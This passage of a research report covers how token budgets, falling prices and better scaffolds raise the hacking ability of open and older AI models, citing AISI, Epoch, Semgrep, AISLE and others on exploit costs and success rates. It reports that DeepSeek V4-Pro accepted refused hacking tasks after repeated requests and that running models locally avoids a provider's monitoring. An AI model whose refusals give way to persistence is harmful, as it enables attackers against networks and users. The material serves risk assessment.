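The best evidence on how a single model responds to a larger token budget comes from AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), which reports results for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The researchers ran six models, released by Anthropic and OpenAI between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks covering software engineering, maths, medicine and expert knowledge. They also reused earlier results from two hacking benchmarks with an overlapping set of ten models.

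All the models ran in a simple agent loop that summarised long records, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. The model could submit an answer, reconsider and submit again up to 999 times, although a second model ended the attempt if the first kept submitting the same answer. In one condition, the model received feedback on whether each submission was correct, while in the other it received only confirmation that the scaffold had saved its answer. Each model made five attempts at every task in each condition.

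The table's third column gives the average gain from raising the usual published budget to the tested one. Because the budget increases differ so much, the fourth column gives the gain per tenfold increase, assuming scores rise linearly with the logarithm of tokens. The last two columns give the gain between the first submission and the best one.

| Benchmark | Budget increase (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Resubmission without feedback | Resubmission with feedback |
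|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

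Terminal-Bench scores seem to rise little only because the usual budget was already close to the tested one. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores hardly rose when the token budget increased 600-fold. Resubmitting answers did help models there, but nearly all of that benefit came within the usual budget. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam differed greatly between models, and the FrontierMath results come from only 12 problems.

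AISI suggests that more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work by running code or testing an exploit. Questions on Humanity's Last Exam offer no built-in check, but telling the model whether it was right had a similar effect, nearly tripling the gain from resubmission. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, so the models could not just try each option. The scoring was generous even without feedback, since an attempt counted as solved if any submission was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks.

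### Newer models make better use of long attempts

McFadyen and colleagues found that on several benchmarks, newer models gained more from a larger token budget than older ones. They ranked the models by release date and by how steeply their scores rose with more tokens, then measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that each model's scores rose more steeply than those of every older model. The correlation was 0.94 on the hacking exercises and 0.60 on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than those of most of the others.

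Newer models mainly solved more tasks, and solved them more consistently. They did not always need fewer tokens for tasks that older models could also solve. Larger token budgets therefore tend to widen the gap between older and newer models on tasks that require a long search, which limits how far an older model can catch up by using more tokens.

Splitting a token budget across separate attempts tended to help older models more on all five benchmarks. The researchers compared one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total budget, and counted a success if any of the ten worked. The average score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, where ten short attempts did worse than one long one for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Someone using a weaker model may therefore do better by restarting it often, if they can recognise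 a success.

All 12 models were closed and at or near the frontier when released, so the study provides only indirect evidence about weaker models. An open model that matches GPT-5's benchmark scores might still be worse at keeping a long attempt on track. The researchers also deliberately kept their scaffold simple, and a better one might have produced larger gains.

### Ten million to fifty million tokens on hacking tasks

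The hacking results are the most relevant to catastrophic risk. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests that AISI ran alongside Irregular, a security company. Each organisation used some of its own private tasks to compare models from before November 2025 with models from that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

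Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Larger budgets helped newer models more than older ones. AISI reports that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget, whereas many earlier ones levelled off quickly because they lost track of their progress or could not recover from mistakes.

The success rate rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If the trend continued, gaining another 25 points would take 25 times as many tokens again, or 1.25 billion.

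At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's attempts cost from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. Almost anyone could afford these prices, but a user would normally pay for failed attempts too. Irregular therefore proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As a hypothetical example, if short attempts cost $1 and succeed 5% of the time, each success costs $20. If long attempts cost $10 and succeed 30% of the time, each success costs about $33. Short attempts are then the better value, but only on tasks they can solve at all.

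AISI later measured the budget's effect on models' time horizons, this time defined as the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model completes with an 80% success rate. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon on hacking exercises from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. AISI estimates that the same change raised the frontier horizon from about 2 hours to 14. It had earlier found that the frontier horizon doubled every 4.7 months with the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, so on these exercises, a budget 20 times as large raised the horizon about as much as roughly a year of progress in models.

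That figure applies to the frontier models of 2026, and it would probably be lower for an older model that loses track of its work. For example, the most demanding hacking test in McFadyen and colleagues' study was a simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models tested, stopped improving at a low level, while Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off only after completing most of the attack.

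## The falling cost of a fixed level of capability

Running costs such as AISI's $10 per hacking attempt are falling, but estimates of how fast range from a few per cent a year to a factor of several hundred, largely because they measure different things:

- **Price per token** is what a provider charges for a million tokens from a given model or type of model.
- **Cost per completed task at a fixed level** is what a user pays to finish a task, or reach a certain benchmark score, with the cheapest model that can do it.
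- **Cost of running the best model of the day** is what a user pays for the highest performance currently available.

The price of a fixed level of capability can fall much faster than the price of the best model. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens, on the usual blend of three parts input to one part output. By December 2024, according to Epoch AI, Microsoft's small open-weight model Phi 4 cost $0.12 and scored 53% on GPQA Diamond, compared with GPT-4's 33%. GPT-4's level of performance on that test had become about 300 times cheaper in 21 months. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra cost $20 on the same blend, so the price per token of OpenAI's best model had fallen by less than half in three and a half years, and Astra can use millions of tokens on a single task.

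### What drives each cost

The price per token falls when chips do more work per dollar, when smaller models replace larger ones, when better software makes models cheaper to run, and when competition reduces profit margins. Outsiders can rarely tell how much each contributes. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the input price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens (Willison, 2026). OpenAI said that rewriting the low-level code that runs its models had reduced serving costs by 20%, which explains only a small part of the price cut.

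In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes. They looked only at open models, which many competing companies can host, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

The cost of a completed task also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it succeeds:

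cost per success = tokens per attempt × average price per token ÷ success rate

The average price per token can be far below the advertised price. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) examined coding agents at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. At low reasoning effort, text the model had already processed made up 90% of tokens but only 27% of spending, while output made up less than 4% of tokens and 54% of spending. These shares imply that an output token cost about 50 times as much as a repeated input token, and that the agents' average price per token was about a sixth of the usual blended price, which assumes three input tokens for each output token. Most price comparisons use that blend, so they can misrepresent what agents cost.

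The cost per success depends as much on the success rate as on the cost of each attempt. On one software fault, agents at low effort succeeded 47% of the time when they received the original bug report, but almost always when they received a structured description. If the attempts cost the same, the structured description would roughly halve the cost per success.

The cost of running the best model tends to rise because users give newer models longer tasks and let them use more tokens. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running benchmarks on frontier models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Redwood Research argues that this growth reflects longer tasks. It estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of the cost of human labour, and that this share has not risen as models have improved.

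### Estimates from 7% to 900 times a year

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis covered six benchmarks. For a given score, it found the cheapest model at each date that could reach that score, then fitted a line to the logarithm of those prices over time. Prices per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. When Epoch dropped data from before January 2024, the median rose to 200. The analysis left out reasoning models because they write many more tokens per answer, which would make their price per token misleading.

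The estimated rate of decline depends on the method. A fitted line shows the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond falling by a factor of 40 a year, while comparing only the first and last prices gives a factor of about 27.

Ruiloba Portilla accounted for token use by multiplying each model's output price by the number of output tokens it needed to complete Artificial Analysis's index of tests. He then measured how fast the lowest cost fell at several score levels. The median fall was by a factor of 73 a year. An average that gave more weight to the more precisely fitted trend lines was a factor of 32,000 a year, mostly because of one score level at which the first model was the very expensive o1. Without that level, the weighted average was a factor of 27 a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell much more slowly, by a factor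 of 5 to 10 a year.

In September 2026, Emberson and Roodman (Epoch AI) published a newer estimate, which Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports as the cost of a fixed score falling by a factor of 13 a year from 2023. Answering a GPQA Diamond question at o3's level cost $0.30 with o3 in January 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna about 18 months later. The estimate covers five benchmarks in maths, science and games, and accounts for how many tokens each model used. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that costs fell 50–52% a quarter in maths and 39–43% a quarter in games, or by factors of about 16 to 19 and 7 to 9 a year.

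Costs also fell fastest when a level of performance was new, by 66% per quarter just after a model first reached a given score, compared with 32% per quarter two years later. Sustained for a year, those rates would cut costs by factors of about 75 and 5. Estimates based on recently reached scores will therefore show a faster fall than those based on older scores. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* gives a possible explanation from the report, that companies can charge a high price for a new ability until competitors catch up.

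Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, looked at the whole market instead of the cheapest adequate model, and found that prices halved every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years among mid-tier ones. These rates don't show how fast the price of a fixed level of capability fell, because the models in each tier improve.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted for this improvement by estimating each model's capability from many benchmarks. The calculation fits prices to the equation

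log(price) = a + b × capability + month effect

so a fall in the month effect is a fall in price at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, prices fell by about 40% a year. Prices of the same models from the same providers fell by only 7% a year. New models usually arrived at similar prices to those they surpassed, so users had to switch models to get most of the benefit.

| Estimate | What it follows | How many times cheaper per year |
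|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Lowest price per token for a fixed score | 50 (median; range 9–900) |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Lowest cost of running one index at a fixed score | 73 (median) |
| Emberson and Roodman | Lowest cost per question for a fixed score | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of reaching a fixed benchmark score | 5–10 |
| Du | Price per token of economy models | 1.9 |
| Zhu | Price per token across the market, adjusted for capability | 1.7 |
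| Zhu | Price per token of the same models | 1.1 |

Following the cheapest adequate model does not explain the whole difference. In Zhu's analysis, the lowest price among models above a fixed capability level fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year, depending on the level. The dates probably matter too, because Epoch's fastest trends began after January 2024, while Zhu measured the fall only from January 2025. Half of the fall in Zhu's main index came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

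### Why the trend per task is unsettled

A fall in the price per token doesn't guarantee cheaper tasks, since a newer model may use more tokens. Zhu estimated the cost per task by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it needed for a fixed set of tests. Depending on the method and the months covered, the estimated cost per task at constant capability rose by 36% a year, rose by 120% or fell by 38%. The margin of error for each estimate included zero change.

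The main problem was that Artificial Analysis had measured each model's token use only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply that figure to every earlier month. The calculation therefore misses any change in a model's token use over its life. Zhu withdrew the per-task result from the paper's first version for lack of evidence.

Zhu had per-task prices for only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of cheapest options, too few to test their figure of a 13-fold fall per year. Epoch's 2025 analysis found that the cost of running benchmarks had fallen at rates similar to the price per token. The largest difference among the six trends it checked was between a 200-fold fall per year in the cost of running the test and a 400-fold fall in the price per token.

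The larger uncertainty is whether benchmark costs reflect the cost of useful work. Developers may train models for particular tests, which makes a given score cheaper without making other tasks cheaper. Emberson and Roodman found that costs fell more slowly on tests with randomised elements, which are harder to prepare for. Zhu found signs that questions from six benchmarks may have leaked. Excluding those benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated fall in price to about 29% a year under the main method.

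For someone who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, the best available estimate is that costs fall 13-fold a year on tasks that resemble these benchmarks. There is much less evidence for long practical tasks, and OpenAI's claims about them concern its own product. OpenAI says that Luna outperforms Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at an estimated cost per task nearly 99% lower.

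### The hardware for open models

People who run open-weight models themselves pay for hardware instead of tokens. A model's total number of parameters largely determines how much memory it needs, even if it uses only some of them for each token. For example, gpt-oss-120b needs memory for all 117 billion of its parameters.

The table gives the memory needed for the weights alone. The context window takes additional memory, especially on long tasks. The rental prices are based on $2 an hour for an H100 chip with 80 GB of memory.

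| Model | Precision | Weights | Hardware | Rental per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 bits | 14 GB | One gaming card | Usually bought |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 bits | 59 GB | One H100 | $2 |
| GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) | 4 bits | 377 GB | One server with eight H100s | $16 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 bits | 1,506 GB | Three such servers | $48 |

Large open models therefore won't run on an ordinary home computer, but a modest budget is enough to rent hardware that can run them. At these prices, $10,000 would rent the eight-chip server for 26 days.

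Epoch AI estimates that models that fit on a gaming graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on benchmarks (discussed in the section on small reasoning models).

Owning the hardware doesn't necessarily save much money. A gaming card writing 50 tokens a second all day would produce about 4.3 million tokens, which would cost about $5 from Luna. Electricity to run a 500-watt machine for the day would cost nearly $2 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, not counting the price of the card. For someone planning harm, the greater advantage is avoiding a provider's monitoring.

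### What $10,000 buys

Suppose a small company has $10,000 to spend on fixing bugs in old software. Each attempt uses 10 million tokens at an average of $1 per million, and 5% of attempts succeed. The company can afford 1,000 attempts at $10 each and should expect 50 successes. At GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, the mix of tokens described above would cost about $1.34 per million instead of $1.

The next table shows what the same budget would buy a year later if the success rate and token use did not change. The last column adds $5 per attempt for a person to check the result, a cost that does not fall.

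| Price trend | Cost of an attempt next year | Expected successes | Expected successes with $5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $10.00 | 50 | 33 |
| Same model, 7% cheaper | $9.32 | 54 | 35 |
| Slow trend, 40% cheaper | $6.00 | 83 | 45 |
| Older capability, 4.7 times cheaper | $2.14 | 234 | 70 |
| Fast trend, 13 times cheaper | $0.77 | 650 | 87 |

With free checks, the fast trend multiplies the number of successes by 13. With $5 checks, it multiplies them by only 2.6, because checking becomes the main expense. (The next section gives AISI's actual costs for hacking tasks with open and closed models.)

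Someone who needs only one success may gain little from falling prices. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 59 attempts already give a 95% chance of at least one success and cost $590. Prices matter much more when success is rare. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, $10,000 buys a 10% chance of success this year. Next year the same amount would buy a 15% chance under the slow trend and a 73% chance under the fast one. If the model cannot do the task at all, lower prices make no difference.

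### Old capability spreads while leaders move ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines who benefits as AI gets cheaper to train. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms reduce the cost of training a model to a given level of capability. This has an access effect, where more people can afford to reach that level, and a performance effect, where everyone can reach a higher level with the same money.

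Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, and training becomes ten times more efficient. A company with $10 million can now train an equally capable model, but a leading company that still spends $100 million gets what would previously have cost $1 billion. The leader stays ahead and is still likely to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Leaders also keep increasing their spending. Hindustan Times cites an Epoch estimate that the cost of training frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020.

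Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest developers should test their models for new dangers and share what they find. Governments can then prepare for a capability before it becomes widely available.

The same reasoning applies to running costs, but open weights and distillation can shorten the delay, because followers don't have to pay for the original training. Early price falls shorten it further. If prices fall 66% per quarter, a task that costs $1,000 when a frontier model first makes it possible would cost about $116 six months later.

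The leaders' advantage offers protection only to the extent that defenders can use it. A developer with a better model may find and fix a software fault before attackers with weaker models discover it, though the fix protects only users who install it. But a model capable enough to be dangerous in itself remains dangerous even when a better one exists. Some defences also take so long to build that the price of a given capability falls before they are ready.

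## Cyberattack capability in scaffolded open and older models

Researchers have tested enhanced weaker models on hacking more than on any other dangerous activity. Many tests are capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, in which an agent must break into a program or decode a file to obtain hidden text called the flag. In others, the agent must find flaws in real software, write an exploit (a program that uses a flaw to attack), or take over a simulated company network.

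### One older model and $36 of computing

Wei and colleagues measured how far an attacker could improve one open-weight model without help from experts or a stronger model. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a 2024 model, in a standard capture-the-flag (CTF) scaffold on 36 tasks from a competition for high-school students. It solved 58% of them in a single attempt. With a budget of 8 hours on an H100 chip, which cost less than $36, the best method raised that score to over 81%.

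The table shows how each of the five methods changed the average number of failed tasks. The starting numbers differ slightly because they are averages over different sets of runs.

| Method | Tasks failed, of 36 | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 15.1, falling to 7.0 after ten attempts | 8 hours buys up to 33 attempts |
| Refined prompts | 16.2, falling to 6.7 after ten attempts | 8 hours buys up to 15 attempts |
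| Longer attempts | 18.7 with 10 rounds of commands, 15.1 with 30 | 2.5 hours for 40 rounds, where gains stop |
| Model rewrites its own scaffold | 16.2, falling to 13.2 after two revisions | About 2 hours per revision |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own successes | 16.2, rising to 16.8 | 7.1 hours |

In plain resampling, every attempt starts from the same prompt, so the model may waste several attempts on the same wrong idea. With refined prompts, the model first reads the record of its last failure and writes a note naming one thing to stop doing and up to three to try. The scaffold adds the note to the next prompt. This takes one extra call to the model and makes each new attempt more likely to try a different approach.

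In these data, refining prompts worked slightly better than resampling. After five attempts, 8.0 tasks remained unsolved with refined prompts and 8.9 with resampling. After ten, the difference was 0.3 of a task. Most of the improvement therefore comes from repeated attempts, which any attacker can make when failure has no consequences.

An attacker with only one attempt can use neither method, and the remaining options are weaker. Letting the model redesign its scaffold on practice tasks helped somewhat. Wei and colleagues report that fine-tuning on 33 successful practice runs also helped with new tasks, but their count of failures shows no gain on a single attempt.

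The model stayed the same throughout, so the scaffold and the extra computation explain nearly all of the gain. Spending $36 made the model much more reliable, but the tasks were easy puzzles for schoolchildren, and the model was still some way from dangerous. On two harder sets of exercises, the same agent failed an average of about 194 of 200 tasks and 37 of 40 in a single run. Tripling the length of its attempts let it solve fewer than two more tasks in each set.

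### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and had written working exploits for some of them. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners so that they could repair their software first. This restriction makes most sense if other models can't do the same work.

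Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much of this capability was already within reach of small open models. Fort founded AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. He gave eight small or inexpensive models the code containing two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased and asked each for a security assessment in a single call, without tools.

All eight models found the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers. The smallest was gpt-oss-20b, which cost $0.11 per million tokens. The flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and finding it requires more careful reasoning. Only gpt-oss-120b explained it fully, while Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, classified the OpenBSD code as safe. Fort concludes that no model is consistently best at security work, and that the system around the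 model matters more than the model. A company could run a cheap model over an entire codebase instead of choosing which parts to check with an expensive one.

The models were less capable with exploits. Given details of FreeBSD's defences, they reasoned sensibly about whether an attacker could use the flaw, but none reproduced the step Mythos Preview used to fit its exploit into the limited space available. Some proposed alternatives, which Fort did not test.

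Ten days after the announcement, the security company Semgrep published its own test, *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It compared three flagship models with two that Semgrep classes as open-source, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, on the same two flaws. Each model made eight attempts at each task with a simple prompt, both on the whole file and on only the function containing the flaw. The table counts attempts in which the model reported the right flaw as its main finding and explained at least part of how the flaw works.

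| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

The models rarely gave a complete explanation, even when they had only one function to read. None gave one for FreeBSD, and three of 40 attempts produced one for OpenBSD. Semgrep argues that AISLE's prompts revealed too much about how the flaws worked, and that recognising a flaw someone has already described is far easier than discovering it.

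Both companies' results can be correct, since Fort states that his models were given the relevant function, often with hints, and that their scores are an upper limit on how they would do in an unaided search. He argues that a good scaffold would narrow the search for them. Semgrep's whole-file test had no such scaffold, and the flagship models failed it too, so it is weak evidence about open models in particular. On single functions, Qwen did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and much better than Gemini. Neither company ran an agent that could search the code, execute it and test its own guesses, which is how Anthropic says Mythos Preview worked.

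Another benchmark, CyberGym, gives an idea of how much the narrowing helps. It asks agents to reproduce known flaws and varies how much information they get about each one. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, GPT-4.1 in an unchanged scaffold succeeded 3.5% of the time with the least information and 17.1% with the most.

### False alarms

A critic pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after developers had repaired it. Fort replied on 9 April, before Semgrep's post, by running six models three times on each version. All six found the flaw in the original in every run. On the repaired version, gpt-oss-120b correctly called the code safe in all three runs, Qwen3 32B in two and Codestral in one. The other three, gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, never did, and often invented reasons why the repair would fail.

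These errors would waste a lot of time across a whole project. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of them flawed, and a model flags all five along with 30% of the safe ones. Checking the roughly 3,000 false alarms would take about 750 hours at 15 minutes each.

Fort answers that the surrounding system is so important because it must discard the false alarms. Running the code can filter out some of them. In a search that noze describes, agents caused 759 crashes across 60 projects, but only 35 still affected the latest versions, and those 35 came from nine distinct unknown flaws. AISLE's record partly supports Fort, since it has used models from several companies to find more than 180 flaws that outside parties have confirmed. But that record can't show how well an outsider would do without AISLE's expertise.

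Both companies' conclusions favor their own products. AISLE sells the kind of system that Fort considers more important than the model. Semgrep sells software that scans code by fixed rules, and its post recommends using such rules to choose which code a language model examines. But both published enough of their prompts and results for others to check, and that matters more than their motives. Semgrep's view of open models changed once newer ones appeared. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June, separate tests by Semgrep and another company, Graphistry, found the new Chinese model GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at security investigation and finding flaws.

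### Separating the harness from the model

The fairest way to separate the scaffold's effect from the model's is to hold one of them constant. In May 2026, Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* did some of both. Open models run in Claude Code trailed Anthropic's Opus on the harder pieces of software, but a better harness closed most of the gap.

Iozzo also found that post-training mattered more than a model's architecture. GLM-5.1 matched Opus on everything he tried, although it has the same base model as the weaker GLM-5. CyberGym results submitted by Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, also suggest this. With all three models run in Claude Code, GLM-4.7 scored 23.5%, GLM-5 scored 43.2% and GLM-5.1 scored 68.7%. If GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 do share a base model, further training by the developer raised the score by about 25 points with the same scaffold.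 Someone using an older model doesn't get that improvement by building a better harness, but can download the newer model for free.

Two security companies have since run many models through their own fixed scaffolds. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini had eight models look for 15 flaws in a small web application. The application's developers had fixed all 15 after the models' training data ended, and the agents had no internet access, so they could not look up the answers. The open models did slightly worse than the best closed ones.

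Open models did even better in a November 2026 test by the Israeli company A Security. The test used newly built web applications, each with 14 planted flaws, and gave every model the same 100 leads to investigate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 13 of the 14 flaws (93%) in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 12 in a typical run, and only GLM-5.3 found every flaw at least once across three runs.

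DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed finding, compared with $10.49 for GLM-5.3 and $9.54 to $31.85, or up to 39 times as much, for the closed models. These costs leave out the work of producing the leads and several other parts of the system, and the comparison included no Anthropic models. As in AISLE's test, the scaffold had already narrowed the search, and the choice of model then changed the result by only one or two flaws.

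### How far open models trail

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the best independent estimate of the gap between open and closed models. In mid-2026, AISI compared two open models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, including Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. In 2025 tests, open models trailed by six to ten months.

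AISI also tested models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps across about 20 computers. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11, about as far as Opus 4.5 got, which is a lag of nearly seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a frontier model for hacking even when it came out. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

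The table gives costs at the developers' advertised prices. The per-task costs cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Model | Network attack, 100 million tokens | Short task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2, compared with Opus 4.6 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with Opus 4.5 | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The gap appears to be narrowing because of newer models. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, and says its results probably underestimate them slightly. The models' safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but accepted it after a few repeated requests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that also tests models, similarly rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as close to that of Opus 4.6, released four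 months earlier.

AISI warned that the gap might widen, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since made some of the largest advances it had recorded. The next major open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, at first seemed to confirm this. AISI and CAISI tested it together in July 2026, and their report, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), places it well behind the newest closed models. One test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and scores how far it gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But at the most severe level, where the attacker can run any code on the target, Kimi K3 succeeded on 0 of the 41 flaws, while the leading closed models succeeded on an average of 20.

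On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so these averages may understate the difference. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. This shows that a downloadable model can sometimes carry out such an attack, but one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

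The network was easier to attack than a real one. It had no defenders or defensive software, the agent faced no penalty for setting off alerts, and the designers had made sure there was a route to the end. AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

### GLM-5.3 and the gap between a fix and its installation

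The hardest exploit level was soon within reach. In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing its weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3, a competitor's model. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. GLM-5.3 also succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks from a harder internal benchmark. Mythos scored 6% on those tasks, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

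This jump probably comes from the model rather than the scaffold. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had also solved none of the internal tasks. Four successes against none prove little alone, but they are consistent with the much larger difference between GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, even though different organisations ran those tests. Anthropic has been calling for regulation and has a commercial reason to portray open Chinese models as dangerous, but Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI had also put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos at producing exploits automatically.

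If they are right, an open model reached roughly the level of Mythos Preview less than five months after Anthropic announced it. In that case, AISI's estimate of four to seven months held for this skill, even though open models had a large advance to match.

When the developers of an open-source browser fix a flaw, the change usually appears in the public code before most users have installed the update. This delay is called the patch gap. In October, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and the public code changes made since that version's release, then had it look for fixes that revealed an exploitable flaw.

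GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on all six Firefox releases published between 17 September and 26 October, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to produce and cost about $1,000. The attacks could have stolen files from the computer of a user who visited a prepared web page. A similar attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

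The six successes were not independent, because every attack also relied on the same unreported flaw, which the model found again each time. Epoch warned Mozilla, which fixed the flaw in its next release. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* adds that Epoch worked in a specially prepared environment and that the results don't mean any user could repeat the attack.

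Both the setup and the newer model seem to have been necessary. Published repairs show an attacker where to look, much as Fort's isolated functions did, but a weaker model gains less from the same clues. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, from June, Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox repairs into working exploits. Anthropic's publicly available models, with their safeguards switched off, produced fewer.

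An exploit can cost little to build when the flaws are already known. Anthropic's researchers had the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combine two publicly known flaws into one exploit, which Kumari says took eight hours and required 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 in tokens. The researchers knew which flaws to choose, and the token cost doesn't include their expertise.

### Simulated companies and a contest on real ones

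The testing company Vals compared open and closed models on two larger simulated networks, and *Wired* reported the results in November 2026. In one scenario, the agent had to enter a company's network through its public website, and in the other it had to break into one company to reach another. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved partners can use, met 81% of the goals on average, while an open DeepSeek model met 73%.

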